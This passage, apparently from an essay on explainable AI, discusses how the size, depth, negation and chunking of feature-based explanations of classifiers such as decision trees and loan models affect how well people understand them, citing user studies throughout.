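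The count also leaves out negation, which can make an explanation harder to understand. In the tree survey, respondents were slower and made more errors when checking statements that contained a negation than when checking positive ones, and negation had a larger effect than a deeper path or more leaves. In the loan classifier's explanations, "no guarantor" and "has a guarantor" count as equally simple. A refusal usually depends on what the applicant lacks, so refusals may be harder to follow than approvals with the same number of features.

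### A short explanation of a large model

A decision tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves. Each decision can be explained with at most ten features, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Suppose the tree has all 1,024 leaves, its features are yes/no, and no path tests the same feature twice. Each path then covers one in 1,024 of the possible inputs, so someone who has read the paths to a hundred leaves can predict the tree's decision for about a tenth of the inputs, with no guarantee about the rest.

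People seem to judge how hard a whole tree is to understand by its number of leaves rather than its depth, the measure that sets k and matters for a single decision. In an early design for their survey, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) warned that simple measures of size correspond poorly to comprehensibility. Yet when respondents later rated 11 trees, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves. The correlation with depth was only 0.57, which could be chance with so few trees. Respondents also had almost no preference on average between two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth four and the other of depth two with some three-way tests.

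Tasks that need more of the tree are also harder. Respondents who had to find an unusual property of a class of animals, such as a bird that can't fly, were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% for classifying one animal. Data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. The largest tree in the survey had 11 leaves. The CART trees that Cooper and colleagues trained with k = 4 or more had more leaves than that on average on most of their datasets, so the survey didn't test trees that large.

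Two models with the same k can differ greatly in this respect. A lender might approve anyone who answers yes to at least four of seven questions. Every decision has an explanation of four features, as in a tree of depth four. But the lender's whole rule fits in one short sentence, while the tree may need 16 lines. I expect most people would find the seven-question rule easier to predict, but none of these experiments compares the two.

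### The case for a limit

The best defence of the limit is that better presentation can't fix an explanation that is too long. If the smallest AXp of a refusal has 50 features, then for any shorter list of features, some applicant has the same values as the refused applicant on that list and still gets the loan. Better wording or a clearer diagram may make the 50 features easier to read, but removing any would lose the guarantee that every applicant who matches the list is refused. A reader who can't cope with 50 features therefore can't have a complete reason in this form.

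*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) makes a related argument about rules that a computer learns and a person has to apply. It proposes a "cognitive window", meaning that a rule helps only if it is simple enough to learn and applying it does not overload working memory. Outside this window, the paper predicts that people will make more mistakes, so an explanation could do harm. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results for the apartment model with eight visible weights, where people did worse than when they saw no weights.

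The limit is necessary only if explanations have to be lists of individual features, and there are other ways to state a reason. If 51 of 101 committee members vote yes, the AXp lists all 51, but "a majority voted for it" is also a clear explanation. Similarly, the lender who requires 20 conditions can tell a successful applicant that she met all of them. These sentences turn a long list into one chunk, much as "CIA" does with three letters.

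Still, the list matters to anyone who wants to check the decision. An auditor who doubts that the committee approved a loan has to confirm 51 votes, even if a short sentence summarizes them. New chunks also take time to process. In Lage and colleagues' study, each new concept slowed participants by about six seconds, compared with one second for a new line. And many models have no such summary. In a linear model with 50 different weights, the reason for a decision may be just that these particular features add up to more than the threshold.

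The evidence on single decisions suggests that people slow down gradually as explanations grow, with no sharp break at seven or anywhere else, so the right k probably depends on the reader and the task. One could measure it directly. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people learned from decision trees to recognise patients who needed further tests for suspected cancer. How well they understood a tree was correlated with its characteristics, so the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to choose between trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, choosing trees this way significantly improved both people's understanding and the accuracy of their classifications. A lender could likewise test models that meet a given k with its own staff and applicants before choosing one.
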